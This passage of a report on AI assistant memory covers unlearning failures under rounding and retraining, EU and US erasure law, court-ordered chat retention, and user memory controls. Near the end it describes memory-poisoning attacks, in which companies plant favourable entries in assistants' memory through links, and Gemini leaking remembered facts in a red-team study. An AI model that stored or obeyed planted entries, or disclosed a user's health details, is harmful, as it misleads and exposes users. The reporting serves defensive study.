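Mishra and Mehreen measured how much gradient ascent with a retain term changed a model with 7 billion weights. About 83% of the weights hadn't changed, and the average change was 0.00003. Their rounding scheme used far wider steps of about 0.27, so even the largest change, 0.0165, was a sixteenth of a step. After rounding, more than 99.9% of the weights were the same as in the rounded original. The size of the step depends heavily on the scheme, but in both studies the changes were too small to remain after rounding.

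Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report how this affects a model's answers on MUSE-News, a test in which a model has to forget BBC articles. Unlearned models had on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles before 4-bit rounding and about 54% after it. The table gives some of the underlying scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct text.

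| | Copying the articles to forget | Knowledge of the articles to forget | Knowledge of the articles to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone, before rounding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a retain term, before rounding | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| With a retain term, after rounding | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, after rounding | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |

Gradient ascent alone made the model forget the target articles by damaging it so badly that it also forgot the articles it was supposed to keep. With a retain term, rounding improved the model's knowledge of both sets, as one would expect if rounding had largely cancelled the edit, including the damage it had done.

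Wang and colleagues' method simulates rounding during unlearning for the weights where forgetting is most fragile, and changes only the layers that matter most for forgetting. It kept both knowledge scores close to where unlearning had left them, but was much less successful at preventing copying, which rose from zero to 21.1.

Sadhu and colleagues go further with a method that edits about 3% of the weights and enlarges any change smaller than a rounding step to a full step. After rounding, the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell by another 4 percentage points instead of recovering, and its general knowledge score stayed within 3 points of the original. Mishra and Mehreen instead require the model's outputs on forgotten text to differ from the original's by a set margin, and they also report that forgetting survives rounding. They argue that this gap in the outputs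 guarantees a large enough gap in the weights, but that is doubtful because many tiny changes to weights can add up to a large change in the output.

Researchers can therefore probably solve the rounding problem. It is also unclear how much rounding affects the large commercial assistants, because the companies generally don't disclose how coarsely they store the weights of the models they run.

### What a little more training brings back

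Rounding can restore only what the original weights contained. Further training can reveal whether the knowledge is still in the unlearned model. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a model forget a set of facts, then retrain it on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. They choose the two groups to share as little information as possible, so if the model recovers facts it wasn't retrained on, it probably never lost them.

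On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the original model scored 57.6%. One unlearning method reduced the score to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After the brief retraining, the score rose to 55.8%.

Xiao and colleagues trace this to where in the model the changes occur. A model represents a text as a long list of numbers, and most of the variation between texts lies along a few directions that many subjects share. Unlearning mostly changes those directions, and so does later training, which makes the changes easy to reverse. In their simplified analysis, the fraction of a change that $T$ steps of retraining reverse along a given direction is roughly

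$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variation along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If ten steps undo most of a change along a major direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variation needs a thousand steps.

Their remedy is to make unlearning work along the minor directions. Alone, it lowered the score after retraining only slightly, from 55.8% to 52.0%. An existing technique from another team lowered it to 37.2%, and the two together lowered it to 31.6%, while general knowledge barely changed. That is a large improvement, but the test covers only one amount and kind of retraining.

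Unlearning can be undone even without an attacker. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can do this, and companies often train a model further after its first release. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that models can seem to forget on standard measures and then recover their earlier behaviour after a little more training. Another paper from the conference is titled *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*.

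### From news articles to one person's messages

These experiments use material that the model knows well. In TOFU, another common benchmark, developers train a model on question-and-answer pairs about invented authors until it can answer the questions, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs. If the woman wrote a thousand words and a company trained on ten trillion, her words would be one ten-billionth of the training data, a share a hundred million times smaller than TOFU's 1%.

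A model probably retains very little of a message that appeared once among so many in its training data. A recovery test would then find nothing before or after unlearning. The failures on news articles therefore show that a company couldn't rely on these methods if her chat did resurface, but not that it would. The model would be more likely to retain an unusual detail that she repeated in many chats, such as a phone number, or anything in a smaller set of chats that the company trained on several times. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger models memorised more of their training text, with word-for-word copying growing faster than the ability to answer reworded questions. After unlearning, though, larger models retained no more of the unwanted material than smaller ones and kept more of their other abilities.

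Her messages would also be harder to define as a target than an article, which has clear boundaries. Hundreds of other people have probably told an assistant that they were leaving a job because of depression, so a model retrained without her chat could still write such letters in the usual way. Removing her chat should therefore barely change the model, and a method that made it noticeably worse at writing about depression would have removed far too much. The company would also first have to find her messages in a training set from which it had removed her name.

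The harm would also differ from that of a stored memory. A shared model that had learned from the March chat wouldn't connect the chat to her, so the training wouldn't make it particularly likely to steer her away from demanding jobs. But it might repeat an identifying detail to someone else. Her saved entries and old chats affect how her own assistant treats her far more than the weights do.

### Memory stored as numbers

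That would change if an assistant stored each user's memory in weights of her own. A developer can do this by leaving the shared model alone and training a small add-on, called an adapter, on one user's conversations. For a table of shared weights $W$, a common design uses

$$W_{\text{user}} = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many, so storing one for each user is feasible.

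If an adapter has learned that the woman is leaving her job because of depression, that fact is spread over thousands of numbers that also affect everything else the adapter does, rather than stored in one readable entry. She could question the assistant, but she couldn't read its memory or correct one line. Even a programmer with the file open couldn't easily tell her what it contained.

Complete deletion, however, would be easier than with a shared model. The company could discard the adapter and train a new one on only the conversations she wanted to keep. This exact unlearning would take little compute because one person's chats are a small training set, but it would require the company to still have those chats and to keep no old copies of the adapter. She could also compare answers with the adapter on and off, which would show the effect of her whole memory but not of any single fact.

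None of the four companies describes its consumer assistant's memory this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all describe entries or summaries that users can read, while Google is less specific about the form of Gemini's "personalized insights". The engineer's account that Willison relayed in 2024 said that every server loads the same file, which is further evidence against per-user weights in Claude at that time. A company could adopt adapters without changing how the assistant looks to users, and a settings page that lists text entries would then no longer show everything the assistant had learned.

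## What must companies erase, and what may they keep?

In the European Union, a user can usually make a company erase what its assistant has stored about her, including notes and summaries the assistant wrote. The company may keep data it needs for a lawsuit or must retain under another law. Regulators disagree about whether the company must also change a model trained on her chats. The United States has no general federal right of erasure, and for several months in 2025 a US court order made OpenAI keep chats that ChatGPT users had deleted.

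### The rights to see, correct and erase

The EU's GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. So if the woman in the running example lives in the EU, the line "User wants less stressful work" is her personal data, even though the system wrote it and even if it is wrong.

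Article 15 lets her find out whether a company holds data about her and get a copy. The company must also tell her why it uses the data, who has received it and how long it plans to keep it. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the court held that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, so a file of unreadable embeddings probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

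This right gives users more access than a memory page does. ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, but OpenAI couldn't omit them from an Article 15 reply just to keep it short. The reply should also cover the safety summaries that users can't otherwise read, unless an exception applies, such as harm to another person's rights. Even if OpenAI's standard export no longer contains memory entries, as Zaman and Hoque report, a European user can still ask for them in writing.

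Article 16 requires the company to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. Whether data is inaccurate depends on its purpose. In *Nowak*, the court pointed out that a candidate can't use this right to correct wrong answers after an exam, because the script records what the candidate knew that day. By the same reasoning, the woman can't have her March chat rewritten after she recovers, since it accurately records what she typed. But a memory entry describing her as depressed is inaccurate if the assistant still treats it as current in September.

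Article 17 is the right to erasure, and it has conditions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, lists six grounds in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). A person can demand erasure if:

- the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose
- she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis
- she successfully objects to the use of the data
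- the company processed the data unlawfully
- EU or national law requires the company to erase it
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent

The company can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, certain archives and research, or legal claims.

A user who wants an assistant to forget something will usually have a legal ground to demand its erasure. If the company relies on consent, as Google does for Gemini's memory in the EU, she can withdraw it. If the company relies on its own legitimate interests, she can object, and it must stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The GDPR also bans the use of health data, like a depression diagnosis, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. If the system saved her diagnosis without such an exception, the company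 held it unlawfully from the start.

The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the user that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

An Article 17 request can also erase more than the delete button does. Clicking "delete" removes one entry, and the user has to find the others herself. If she instead asks the company in writing to erase everything it holds about her health and her reasons for leaving her job, including summaries, extracted facts and index entries, the company has to search for that data.

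### How far the duty reaches

The GDPR doesn't mention assistant memory, so the table applies its general rules to each place where the fact might be.

| Where the fact is | Is it personal data? | What erasure probably requires |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat or saved memory | Yes | Deleting it, unless an exception applies |
| Summary or inferred entry | Yes, even if wrong | Deleting it, or rewriting it without the fact |
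| Search index | Yes, while someone can link it to her | Removing the entry rather than hiding it |
| Records that only imply the fact | Yes | Depends on what she asked for |
| Backup | Yes | Letting it expire on schedule, and deleting the fact again if the company restores the backup |
| Trained model | Disputed | Disputed |

Records that imply a fact are the hardest case apart from the model. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive even if it only indirectly reveals sensitive information. The data in that case was a spouse's name, which could reveal a person's sexual orientation. An appointment with a depression specialist would seem to count as health data by the same reasoning. The company wouldn't automatically have to delete the appointment, but it would struggle to argue that the appointment is unrelated to a user's request to forget her depression.

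The GDPR deals only indirectly with how memories influence an assistant's behavior. If a surviving entry leads the assistant to steer a user away from demanding jobs, she can have that entry erased. If the assistant has already applied for part-time jobs in her name, Article 17 doesn't undo the applications. Article 15 also gives her little help in finding out which memory affected an answer, because it requires an explanation of the logic behind automated decisions only when they have legal or similarly serious effects, and interview advice doesn't qualify.

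### What regulators found in 2026

The EDPB's report covers an investigation of how organisations handle erasure in practice. During 2025, 32 authorities approached 7,943 organisations, and 764 responded. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". They kept finding the same seven problems:

1. Organisations had no written procedure for erasure requests, or an incomplete one. Seventeen authorities raised this.
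2. They gave staff little or no training.
3. They told people too little about the right and how to use it.
4. They misapplied the exceptions, sometimes without looking at the individual case.
5. They didn't know how long they should keep data.
6. They had no proper way to handle erasure in backups.
7. They "anonymised" data instead of deleting it, and did so badly.

The main report has no findings about AI systems. Public bodies sent 431 of the responses, and most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so the results are weak evidence about companies with hundreds of millions of users. The last two problems still matter a good deal for assistants.

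Half of the authorities had concerns about backups. Many organisations left them out of erasure by default and gave no justification. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup can be unwise, because an organisation needs an intact copy after a cyberattack. An organisation that leaves a backup unaltered for this reason should keep a list of erasure requests and carry them out again on any system it restores. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", but the EDPB is still considering guidance on what that means for backups. One authority found organisations that deleted data in stages over such long periods that it couldn't easily tell whether they met the requirement.

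Some organisations had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which doesn't count as erasure. Conversations are especially hard to anonymise. If a company removed the woman's name from the March chat but left her employer, her job title and her manager's name in the letter, a colleague could recognise her. OpenAI's exception for chats that it has stripped of identifying details and unlinked from the account therefore depends on how thoroughly it removes those details, which outsiders can't check.

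The maximum fine for breaching these rights is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines the EDPB gives as examples are far smaller. A Dutch company paid €6,000 for ignoring requests. A Finnish parking company was fined €75,000, partly for keeping data too long, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

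If a model contains someone's personal data, that person can in principle demand that the company erase it. In December 2024, the EDPB concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that regulators have to judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data from it or that a query could produce the data, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

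The Hamburg data-protection authority had reached the opposite conclusion in a discussion paper that July. It argued, roughly, that training a language model stores statistical relationships between fragments of words rather than entries about people. It said a fragment that isn't tied to a person isn't personal data, and attacks that recover training text may take too much effort to change that. On this view, users' rights to access, correction and erasure apply to an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself.

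The point about fragments isn't very convincing. Every computer file stores text as numbers, and a medical record doesn't stop being personal data when a hospital saves it. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. The answer depends on whether someone can get the information out, and some models do repeat parts of their training data word for word. Hamburg's view does have practical advantages, though. Most of what a model learns isn't about anyone in particular, and a duty to retrain it for every erasure request would be hard to defend.

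The guidance on AI from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office treats the training data and the model separately. A company can usually remove one person from a training set and still train the system, so it has little excuse for refusing. It doesn't have to delete the model unless the model contains the person's data or someone can infer the data from it. In that case, the company may be unable to erase the data without retraining or deleting the model. The guidance illustrates this with older kinds of model, including some that store individual training examples by design, which can be cheap to retrain. For a large language model, a company would have to choose between very expensive retraining and an approximate method of erasure that may not last.

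The woman has little hope of getting a model changed after training. Her right covers only information about her, so she would probably need some evidence that the model can produce it, and the model may not be able to reproduce a chat that appeared once in a huge training set. If a company trained on her data unlawfully, a regulator could order it to erase part of the training set or, if that isn't possible, the whole set or even the model. But the regulator has to consider whether the order is proportionate, including its cost, and is unlikely to make a company destroy a major commercial model over one chat.

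The EDPB's list of voluntary safeguards is more useful to the user. A company could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to use their rights. It could let anyone opt out without giving a reason. It could also accept reports of personal data that a model has memorised, and use them to test unlearning methods. The EDPB treats these safeguards as ways to reduce the harm of training, so applying an unlearning method doesn't by itself show that a company has met Article 17.

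Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the EDPB's opinion, and expects national authorities to diverge. However, the EDPB does list a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice as an example of one that can't be anonymous. An adapter trained on one user's conversations in order to remember her would almost certainly not be anonymous either, so users would have a much stronger legal claim to have an adapter erased than a shared model.

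Even erasing the training copy of a chat can be difficult once the company has removed the user's ID. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to answer her access or erasure request unless she provides information that lets it identify her. The woman could send the company the text of her March chat so it can search for a match. If she has already deleted the chat, she can do this only if she kept a copy.

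### Changes the EU is considering

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU, in which national governments vote, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The two must then negotiate before the amendments can become law.

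The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information wouldn't necessarily count as personal just because it could identify someone. That might have exempted some unlinked training copies from erasure. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the change.

The Council's text would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, with a right for people to object. In the privacy group noyb's *AI*, its founder, Max Schrems, calls the change "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". The EDPB already accepts that legitimate interests can justify training, but a company has to weigh them against the interests of the people whose data it uses. noyb objects that the new clause would decide this in the companies' favour in advance, even for people who have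 never been their customers. The woman could still use the right to object as a route to erasure, but it would help her most before training.

Another proposal concerns sensitive data that a model has memorised. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission as explaining that a company that finds such data should remove it. If that would mean re-engineering the model, the company should instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other people. The law would then openly accept suppression in place of deletion. That seems sensible for model weights, since removing data from them works poorly, but the data would be protected only while the filter stays in place.

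The Commission would also let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect audits like Dash and colleagues' study, which depended on access requests that a company might call abusive. The EU's data-protection authorities want the test to depend on whether the person intends abuse, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. That would be safer for researchers, because someone who asks for their own data to share it isn't trying to harm the company.

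### Deletion rights in the United States

California has one of the strongest privacy laws in the United States, but its deletion right is narrower than the EU's. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a larger business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. It can refuse for reasons including security, legal obligations and some internal uses that the customer would expect.

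The words "collected from" make it unclear whether companies must delete derived records. The Act's definition of personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics and psychological trends, which is a fair description of a memory summary. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see such inferences. But if the woman's assistant worked out "User wants less stressful work" from other remarks, it didn't collect that line from her. A company could therefore argue that it has to show her the line but doesn't have to delete it. That would be a strange result, and a company that already offers a delete button has little reason to insist on it.

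California's rules on backups are clearer than the EU's. When a user asks a business to delete data, the business can leave copies in a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose.

In 2024, California amended its definition of personal information to state that it can exist in many formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This comes close to the EDPB's view and makes Hamburg's argument about fragments hard to use in California. The amendment doesn't specify what a company must do to a model after a deletion request, so it is unclear whether retraining the model, filtering its outputs, or relying on one of the exceptions would be enough.

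The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and had misled users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical face descriptions made without users' express consent, and any face-recognition models developed with users' photos. In this report's terms, the order covered source records, derived records and weights.

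A 2023 case against Amazon involved data closer to an assistant's memory. The FTC alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant, the company kept transcripts of them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also barred it from using voice data to create or improve products after a customer had asked the company to delete that data.

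These cases don't give individual users a right to erasure. The FTC chooses which companies to pursue, and both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the remedy. Everalbum's face-recognition models were also far cheaper to replace than a large language model. But the FTC's approach gives some legal force to the help pages users depend on. The FTC could treat it as deceptive if Anthropic falsely states that a list contains everything Claude remembers, or if OpenAI promises to delete chats within 30 days and keeps them.

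### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation.

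The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers, but not to Enterprise or Edu customers, as OpenAI explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It covered private chats too. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could open it. During those months, a chat that a user deleted disappeared from her account but stayed in storage, and she had no way to make OpenAI erase it. ChatGPT couldn't use the stored copy in its answers.

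OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the news organisations that the judge approved on 9 October. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, reports that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and any data from accounts that the Times had flagged. In an October update, OpenAI described the saved logs as limited user data from April to September 2025.

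Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK are exempt from this continued storage. OpenAI's statement that it is "no longer" required to keep them suggests that the original order did cover them. The GDPR may explain the exemption, but it didn't stop OpenAI from keeping the chats initially. Its exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or national law, so a US court order doesn't automatically qualify. The exception for legal claims might have applied, but it would be hard to argue that OpenAI needed every deleted chat in Europe for a lawsuit in New York.

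The next dispute was over which chats OpenAI had to give the Times. The Times asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and the dispute later narrowed to 20 million. OpenAI described these in a 12 November 2025 post as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so they are separate from the deleted chats of 2025. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them, and OpenAI asked her to reconsider and then appealed. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026, and OpenAI complied.

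OpenAI first ran a process meant to remove or mask names and other private details, and it restricts how the Times can copy or print the conversations. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, because some conversations, like the woman's resignation letter, would be hard to anonymise. OpenAI also complains that the judge relied on a precedent in which Anthropic had been willing to produce five million of its users' conversations.

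OpenAI, which is a party to the lawsuit, presents the Times's requests as an invasion of privacy. The newspaper needed evidence, because the best way to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces articles is to read its past responses. But the people whose chats are in the sample were not involved in the case.

### When the company is for sale

A company can also pass its users' data to a new owner. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the sale still needs court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the service will keep running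 and user data will move with it, except the accounts and data of users under 18.

US bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a sale of personal information would break the privacy policy the company had when it went bankrupt, the court must appoint an independent ombudsman to advise on privacy, and the sale can go ahead only if the court approves it after a hearing. But many privacy policies allow data to pass to a buyer, so a sale would not break them.

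Adult users who don't want the new owner to have their chats would do best to delete them before the sale closes. Some of those chats may matter in court, though. Character.AI has faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and a company in a US lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. Deleting every minor's data instead of transferring it would protect most of those users, but could also destroy the record of what the chatbot said to the ones who died.

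### Deletion can destroy evidence

The 20 million conversations illustrate the case for deletion. Once a company has stored a chat, a court can demand it, a thief can steal it, and the company can sell it if it goes bankrupt. The user may have no say in any of this. A promise to limit access to a few employees doesn't help if a judge later orders the company to hand over the chat.

But stored memories can also be evidence of what an assistant did. Suppose the woman connects her email, and the assistant mentions her depression in a message to a recruiter. Gemini leaked remembered facts in emails like this when Jarin and colleagues deliberately tried to make it do so. To show what happened, she would need the memory entry, the chat in which she asked for the email, and ideally a log of what the system retrieved. She might understandably want to delete everything about her depression first,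 but that would destroy much of her proof, and the recruiter would still have the message.

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a user who needs data for a legal claim can require the company to keep it when it would otherwise be deleted. This is called restriction, and it bars the company from using the data for most other purposes without her consent. She should first make an access request and save the copy, then ask for restriction, and ask for erasure only when the dispute is over. An assistant's settings page could offer the same option through a button beside "delete" that stops the assistant from using an entry and seals it for a fixed period.

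Sealing a record keeps it available to a court that needs it but stops the assistant from using it. OpenAI did something similar with deleted chats in 2025, but it had to do so for nearly all users and against their wishes.

The judge's question about deleted chats probably didn't require keeping them all. Suppose one deleted chat in 10,000 contained copied articles. With a random sample of $n$ chats and a true rate of $p$, the margin of error, as a share of the rate itself, is about

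$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{np}}$$

With a sample of a million chats, $np$ is 100 and the margin of error is about 20% either way. That is accurate enough to show whether deleted chats contain much more copied material than the rest, and OpenAI could have deleted every chat outside the sample on schedule.

Sampling doesn't help when someone needs a particular conversation, and that person may not be the user. If a man uses an assistant to plan the harassment of a former partner and then deletes the chats, he has the same right to delete them as the woman with depression has to delete hers, but the former partner may lose the evidence. Companies deal with this partly by keeping content that their safety systems flag. That exception protects victims only if the systems detect the danger, and it lets the company decide what to keep.

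## Does user control of memory work as oversight?

Memory controls are good for fixing individual mistakes, because the user knows better than anyone whether an entry about her is true. They are a much weaker check on the assistant as a whole. Some users don't know the controls exist or never open them, a harmful entry can look like a harmless one, and a memory page doesn't cover everything that influences the assistant's behavior.

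### Do people use the controls?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many users open, edit or clear their assistant's memory. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked ChatGPT users whether they had known about the memory feature and whether they planned to delete anything from it, but the paper doesn't report their answers. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which can show how people misunderstand the controls but not how many do.

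*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, reports on interviews with 18 people in China, mostly young students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought memory ended with the chat, while others believed it fed their conversations into the model's training data. Others correctly guessed that the system picks out or summarises what they say, and several said they had no idea how it worked. One participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database.

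These beliefs probably affect whether people use the controls. Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat has no reason to look for a memory page, and someone who thinks everything goes into training may see no point in deleting an entry.

Many of the participants protected themselves earlier, by leaving bank details or names out of what they typed. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study of people who use companion chatbots, also found that most participants who tried to manage their chatbot's memory did so by watching what they said, though some removed conversations. Such caution can fade, since participants also described sharing more as the chatbot came to feel more human.

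In the interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one participant learned that assistants keep memories, and another reported not noticing when an assistant saved something. A third expected finer controls to be "probably overwhelming", but still wanted a way to make an assistant forget health symptoms. Two participants did check their assistants. Their methods included asking what the assistant knew and inspecting its memory through developer tools.

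Even motivated users have trouble deleting information from an AI system's memory. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) surveyed 146 US users who had wanted an AI system to forget something. Some couldn't find the right conversation or the delete control. Some did nothing because they didn't know what would work, and others deleted things repeatedly without feeling sure that the information was gone. Several had shared too much while distressed, drunk or short of sleep, when people can't be expected to censor themselves.

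Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a prototype in which users choose categories once, such as health or romantic relationships, and the software keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. If the woman in the running example had chosen health, FENCE should have blocked the whole March chat, including the material for "User wants less stressful work". A filter that checks entries one at a time could let that entry through. In a test, 15 people rated FENCE as more usable and trustworthy than a page for deleting memories later. Each session lasted about an hour and measured impressions, so the test can't show whether FENCE would deserve that trust in daily use.

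People also seem to know little about how companies handle chats in general. In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, 43% knew none of six basic facts, one of which was that deletion settings differ between companies. DuckDuckGo offers a rival private chat service, and the survey didn't ask about memory pages.

### More control can mean more disclosure

Giving people control over their information can lead them to reveal more of it, an effect known as the control paradox. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2012) demonstrated this in three experiments, long before AI assistants had memory.

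In the first experiment, 132 students answered personal questions for a new campus website. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group faced less exposure but had less control over whether their profiles were published. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. In a second experiment, with 200 students, the researchers told some of them that faculty, a riskier audience, could read the profiles too. This made students more guarded when publication was uncertain, but had much less effect when it was certain.

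In the third experiment, which is the closest to a settings page, researchers asked 134 people about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. One group agreed to publication by answering a question, while the other groups also had to tick a box to allow it. The boxes only gave people an extra chance to refuse, but the researchers' measure of disclosure rose by about 25 percentage points with one box for all the answers and by 36 with a box for each question. Everyone given a single box ticked it. One group could also allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, and all of them did, although those details make a person easier to identify.

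These experiments concern publication to other people, and Brandimarte and colleagues point out that there is no objective standard for how much disclosure is too much. They didn't test a delete button. If such a button does make users more open, though, whether it protects them depends on how often they press it. Suppose it raises the number of sensitive facts a user shares from $d$ to $1.31d$, the ratio between the two groups in the first experiment. If she deletes a share $q$ of those facts, and a share $s$ of the deleted facts survives, the assistant still has

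$$1.31\,d\,\bigl(1 - q(1-s)\bigr)$$

With $s = 0.18$, about the average leakage rate that Jarin and colleagues measured for ChatGPT after deletion, the user has to delete at least 29% of the facts to leave the assistant with fewer than $d$. The numbers come from very different settings, so this is only an illustration. But a user who talks more freely because of the delete button and never presses it is worse off than she would be without it.

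### A test of YouTube's buttons

A control can also do less than users expect. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) reports a test of YouTube's controls for stopping unwanted video recommendations. For the test, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop recommending" button to videos.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a different type of its own feedback. In the fifth, the button did nothing, as a placebo, and the sixth group saw no button. Mozilla measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those the volunteers had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

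According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, YouTube objected that its tools are meant to block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. That is a fair defence of the engineering, but a person who removes a video about gruesome injuries probably wants fewer videos like it. Similarly, a person who deletes a line about depression from an assistant's memory probably wants the assistant to stop treating her as depressed.

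The same method could be used to test assistants, although the percentages don't carry over because assistants use stored information differently. A company could randomly give some consenting users a working version of "Don't mention this again" and others a placebo, then compare the assistant's answers. People may seldom use such controls, since only 27% of the study's volunteers rejected even one video in almost seven months. One group in six had no added button, but all the volunteers had installed a tool designed for this purpose.

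### Entries that someone else planted

Planted entries are a harder test of whether reading a memory page works, because someone wrote them to influence the user. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different attempts, by 31 companies, to get assistants to store favourable notes about those companies. A user who followed what looked like a helpful link could end up with an entry naming the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses, and some offered health or financial advice.

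Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and found that results varied between assistants and over time as defences improved. A successful entry could still matter a good deal, because in Hagar's experiment a single remembered sentence changed which sources the models cited.

In Microsoft's demonstration, the planted entry appeared on the memory page in plain words, so a user who read the page would see it, but recognising it as planted is harder. Microsoft advises people to remove memories they don't remember creating, but that describes nearly everything on the page. Users had rarely asked for the entries that Dash and colleagues examined, although, as Zaman and Hoque note, OpenAI's help page told users that they were "in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A planted note that the user trusts a certain finance website looks just like the notes an assistant writes on its own, and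 a user who once read an article there has even less reason to doubt it.

A user would probably notice the clumsiest attempts, which tried to insert whole paragraphs of marketing copy, but could easily miss a short, plausible insertion. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation, but the model's explanation would be weak evidence.

Showing where each entry came from would help more. If the page showed that the assistant had saved the note on 3 February, just after the user opened a link from the company praised in the note, most people would see the problem. The study of Chinese users recommends labelling entries with their origin and suggests holding new memories until the user approves them. Approval would stop many planted entries, but assistants can save memories so often that people may tire of the requests and start approving them without reading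 them.

### What the user knows best

The case for user control is strongest for simple factual errors. The woman knows whether she has recovered from depression, and the user who asked for bands like Nirvana knows whether he likes Nirvana. An auditor would have to ask them. Software is a poor substitute for their judgement. ConMem, a program that tests memories before saving them, missed most of the ones users didn't want stored.

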